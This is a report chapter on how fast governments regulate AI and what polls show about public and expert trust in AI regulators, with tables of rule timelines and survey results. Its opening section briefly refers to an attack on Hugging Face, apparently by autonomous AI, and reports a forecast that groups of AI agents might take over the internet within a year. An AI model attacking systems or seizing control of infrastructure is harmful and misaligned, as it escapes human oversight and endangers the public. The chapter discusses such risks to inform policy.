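### Too slow, or starting to respond

*As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, by Satariano and Kang, states the pessimistic view in its title, and the record of the main binding rules partly supports that view.

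| Rule | From first proposal to force | Does it cover an accident before release? |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | 4 months | No |
| California's law | 12 months, or 23 counting the vetoed bill | Partly |
| New York's law | 22 months | Partly, in much the same way |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months until the Commission could fine | Partly, since they apply to models on the EU market |
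| EU duties for high-risk uses | 6 years 7 months, if there is no further delay | No |

The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act three weeks after the attack for which they were most needed. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a European association of small technology companies that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained of Europe's silence.

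The speed of the response to AI also gives some reason for optimism. American regulators took about half a century after the first warnings to start cutting lead in petrol, and governments took 13 years to agree on limits for CFCs. Within four months of the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had questioned the leading developers, six companies had accepted outside audits in principle, and California had passed a law on auditors. American voters had also elected a Congress more willing to regulate. House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety that plans to investigate incidents as they happen. Car and aviation safety improved in a similar way, with rules following public anger over accidents.

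The two readings differ on how much time is left. If Congress took up a bill in January 2027 and needed the 22 months that New York did, the law would take effect in November 2028. In September, Amodei warned that a group of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest. If he is right, only the rules already in force will matter, but if his estimate is two years too early, an ordinary timetable might be fast enough. His estimate is a judgement by someone with a stake in the debate, and nobody has a reliable way to check it.

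The Boeing 737 MAX crashes suggest that regulation depends less on how reliable institutions are when regulators already have the power to act. Congress took 21 months after the second crash to change the law on certification, but the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the planes in three days because it already had the power to do so. The European Commission has had a similar power over AI models since August 2026. No US federal law gives an official that power, but the FRONTIER Act would.

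## Surveys of public trust and expert opinion

A regulator with strong legal powers still needs public support, because voters elect the legislators who set its budget and can take its powers away. Pollsters can measure that support but not the regulator's reliability, since people may trust a weak regulator or distrust a good one.

### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

In early 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The sample outside the United States was 28,333 adults, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew counted "a lot" or "some" as trust, and "not too much" or none as distrust. The table combines medians from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) and *Trust in own country to regulate use of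 AI*. The medians give each country equal weight, regardless of population.

| Who would regulate AI | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's own country | 55% | 32% |
| The European Union | 53% | 34% |
| The United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

In India, 89% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22% in Greece. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU, but only about four in ten Italians and Greeks did. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while people in most of the European countries surveyed distrusted it. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese people trusted China.

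Many people seem to have based their answers on their general opinion of these governments. In Turkey, 57% of those who viewed the United States favourably trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who viewed it unfavourably. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else.

Trust also corresponded poorly to the state of the law. It was highest in India, which had no general AI law, and lowest in Greece, where the EU's AI Act was already law. The European Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so the EU's good score can't reflect approval of its enforcement.

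### Judging rules that few people know

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Overall, 70% agreed that AI regulation is needed, with national figures ranging from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. Only 43% thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate, a figure that combines answers to four statements, such as "There is adequate regulation of AI". The share was 55% in emerging economies and 37% in advanced ones. India had the highest share, at 73%, and Finland had one of the lowest, at 23%.

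However, 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any, although the AI Act applied there too. If 17% of people know of a rule and 43% call the rules adequate, at least 26% must approve of rules they have never heard of. Downs's theory of voters would predict this ignorance. These people may have assumed that a government would not leave something so important unregulated.

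People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them. When the researchers asked who should regulate AI, respondents could agree with as many options as they liked, and each of the five options won a majority:

- international law (76%)
- industry, government and existing regulators together (71%)
- the government or existing regulators (69%)
- the industry itself (65%)
- a dedicated, independent AI regulator (64%)

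In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) describe 70% support for regulation as a "strong public mandate". This overstates the result, because people can agree that regulation is needed without choosing a regulator or accepting any drawbacks.

Support for possible regulators looks different when people have to choose among them. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the progressive American polling project Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry were picked by 48%, a new federal agency by 33%, AI companies by 21% and an international organisation by 21%, while 17% trusted none of the options. The two surveys covered different populations, so the question format may explain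 only part of the difference.

### Too little regulation or too much

American pollsters asked several versions of this question in 2026. *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows* (Weingarten, 2026) reported on a University of Pennsylvania survey in May. The Center Square, a news service, polled 2,585 registered voters in June. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, covers an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

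| Poll | Too little, or want more | About right | Too much, or want less |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, May | Nearly two thirds | Not reported | Not reported |
| The Center Square, June | 45% | 23% | 13% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Two thirds | 22% | Not reported |
| Navigator Research, October | 66% | Not reported | 12% |

The first two results came out within weeks of each other but differ by about 20 percentage points. In The Center Square's poll, 19% of respondents gave none of the three answers, presumably because they were unsure. Excluding them raises the "too little" share from 45% to 56% (45/81), which would account for about half of the gap.

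The surveys are much more dependable on whether people want more or less regulation than on the size of the gap between the two groups. Wherever the pollsters reported both answers, people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those who wanted less by more than three to one. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that in all 50 states more people worried about too little regulation than about too much.

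Most supporters of both US parties want more regulation of AI. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate it. Reuters and Ipsos found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter rules, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. That poll included 3,526 registered voters, according to *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. But only a third of the Republicans polled said that the Trump administration was failing to take AI's risks seriously. Many Republicans evidently want stricter rules but are reluctant to criticise their own president for not making them.

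Support for regulation is broad, but for most people it isn't a priority. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who ignores AI may therefore lose few votes.

The polls cast doubt on one common argument against safety rules, that the country must put beating China first. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents could call both important, so the poll doesn't show how much of a lead over China they would give up for safety.

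### Government compared with companies

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found, in a February survey of 5,119 adults, that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows how the two parties' views changed, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

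| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, and Republicans replaced Democrats as the party more confident in government. This suggests that confidence in a regulator depends heavily on which party is in power, although some Democrats may have been reacting to policy, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The national total can hide this shift because the two parties' changes partly cancel out. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in Fox News polls, 39% of voters were confident in 2023 that the federal government could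 regulate AI properly, compared with 36% in 2026.

Wording also affects the results. In Pew's international survey of early 2025, 47% of Americans distrusted their country to regulate AI, whereas 62% in 2024 and 67% in 2026 lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" to do so. Distrust is unlikely to have fallen and risen again by that much in 18 months. People probably answer more favorably about their country than about its government.

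In the ABC poll, 49% of Americans trusted neither party with the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults in which the share was 39%.

Many people who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI still want it to do more. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. If 66% of Americans want more regulation and 67% have little confidence in the government to regulate well, at least 33% must hold both views. This minimum is rough because the two figures come from different polls eight months apart.

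Holding both views is reasonable. Someone who lacks confidence in the government may be comparing it with an ideal regulator, while the Georgia question compares it with a real alternative, as Demsetz recommended. But that question forces a choice that many people would rather not make. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports that when the network let voters assign responsibility to both the tech industry and the federal government, 54% gave a great deal to the industry and 51% to the government.

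### What experts expect

In 2024 Pew also surveyed 1,013 American AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it, not far below the public's 62%. Expertise apparently increased people's confidence in AI much more than their confidence in its regulators.

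Pew also asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. Among the experts, 56% worried more that it would not go far enough, as did 58% of the public. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) later described the public's answer as a view that the government had "not gone far enough", although Pew had asked about what the government would do in the future.

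More than two years later, Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety, so the majority's worry has proved better founded than the minority's. This is only a loose test, because people can worry about an outcome without predicting it, and they disagree about how much regulation is enough.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists in AI safety and governance what developers of advanced AI should do, and 51 replied. Almost all of them agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release and allow outside audits. Governments therefore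 have expert advice available, but the survey doesn't show whether they will act on it.

In the summer of 2020, Pew and Elon University asked experts whether most AI systems in 2030 would follow ethical principles focused on the public good. Of the 602 who answered, including developers, business leaders and activists, 68% expected that most would not. The respondents chose whether to take part, so they may not represent experts in general, and nobody can check the prediction until 2030. Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that the EU's rules for high-risk AI would change American products worldwide also cannot be tested until those rules take effect.

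Forecasting panels and prediction markets avoid some of this vagueness by using specific questions, such as whether a particular bill will become law by a certain date. But a correct forecast may be weak evidence of whether institutions are reliable. Someone who predicted in June 2025 that New York would enact its AI safety bill would have been right, even though the final law dropped the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

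Having so few major AI laws also makes it hard to identify good forecasters. If 100 people each tossed a coin to predict the outcome of five bills, about three would get all five right (0.5^5 ≈ 3%). And a forecast of failure may spur people to prevent that failure, as Kennedy hoped when he warned about the spread of nuclear weapons.

### How trust affects a regulator's work

People cooperate more readily with an authority they consider legitimate. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about the police and courts. Those who saw these institutions as legitimate said they broke the law less often, though Tyler had only their own accounts of their conduct. If the same is true of AI, engineers would be more likely to report dangers to a regulator they trust, and companies would be more willing to share test results with it before the law requires them to.

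The partisan swing in Pew's figures is a serious problem for any American regulator. If each party distrusts the agency whenever the other party runs it, a new president could weaken it without upsetting supporters. The popularity of independent experts in Navigator's poll suggests one remedy, which is to leave an agency's technical judgements to experts a new president cannot easily replace. These experts would still depend on the government for legal powers and money, so they could not be entirely outside politics.

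Trust can also do harm when a regulator doesn't deserve it. In the Melbourne survey, people who thought AI rules were adequate were much more likely to trust AI systems (a correlation of 0.67) and somewhat more likely to use them (0.45). These correlations don't establish causation, but if confidence in the rules does encourage people to use AI, a weak regulator could be more dangerous when the public trusts it, because more people would rely on products it had wrongly approved.
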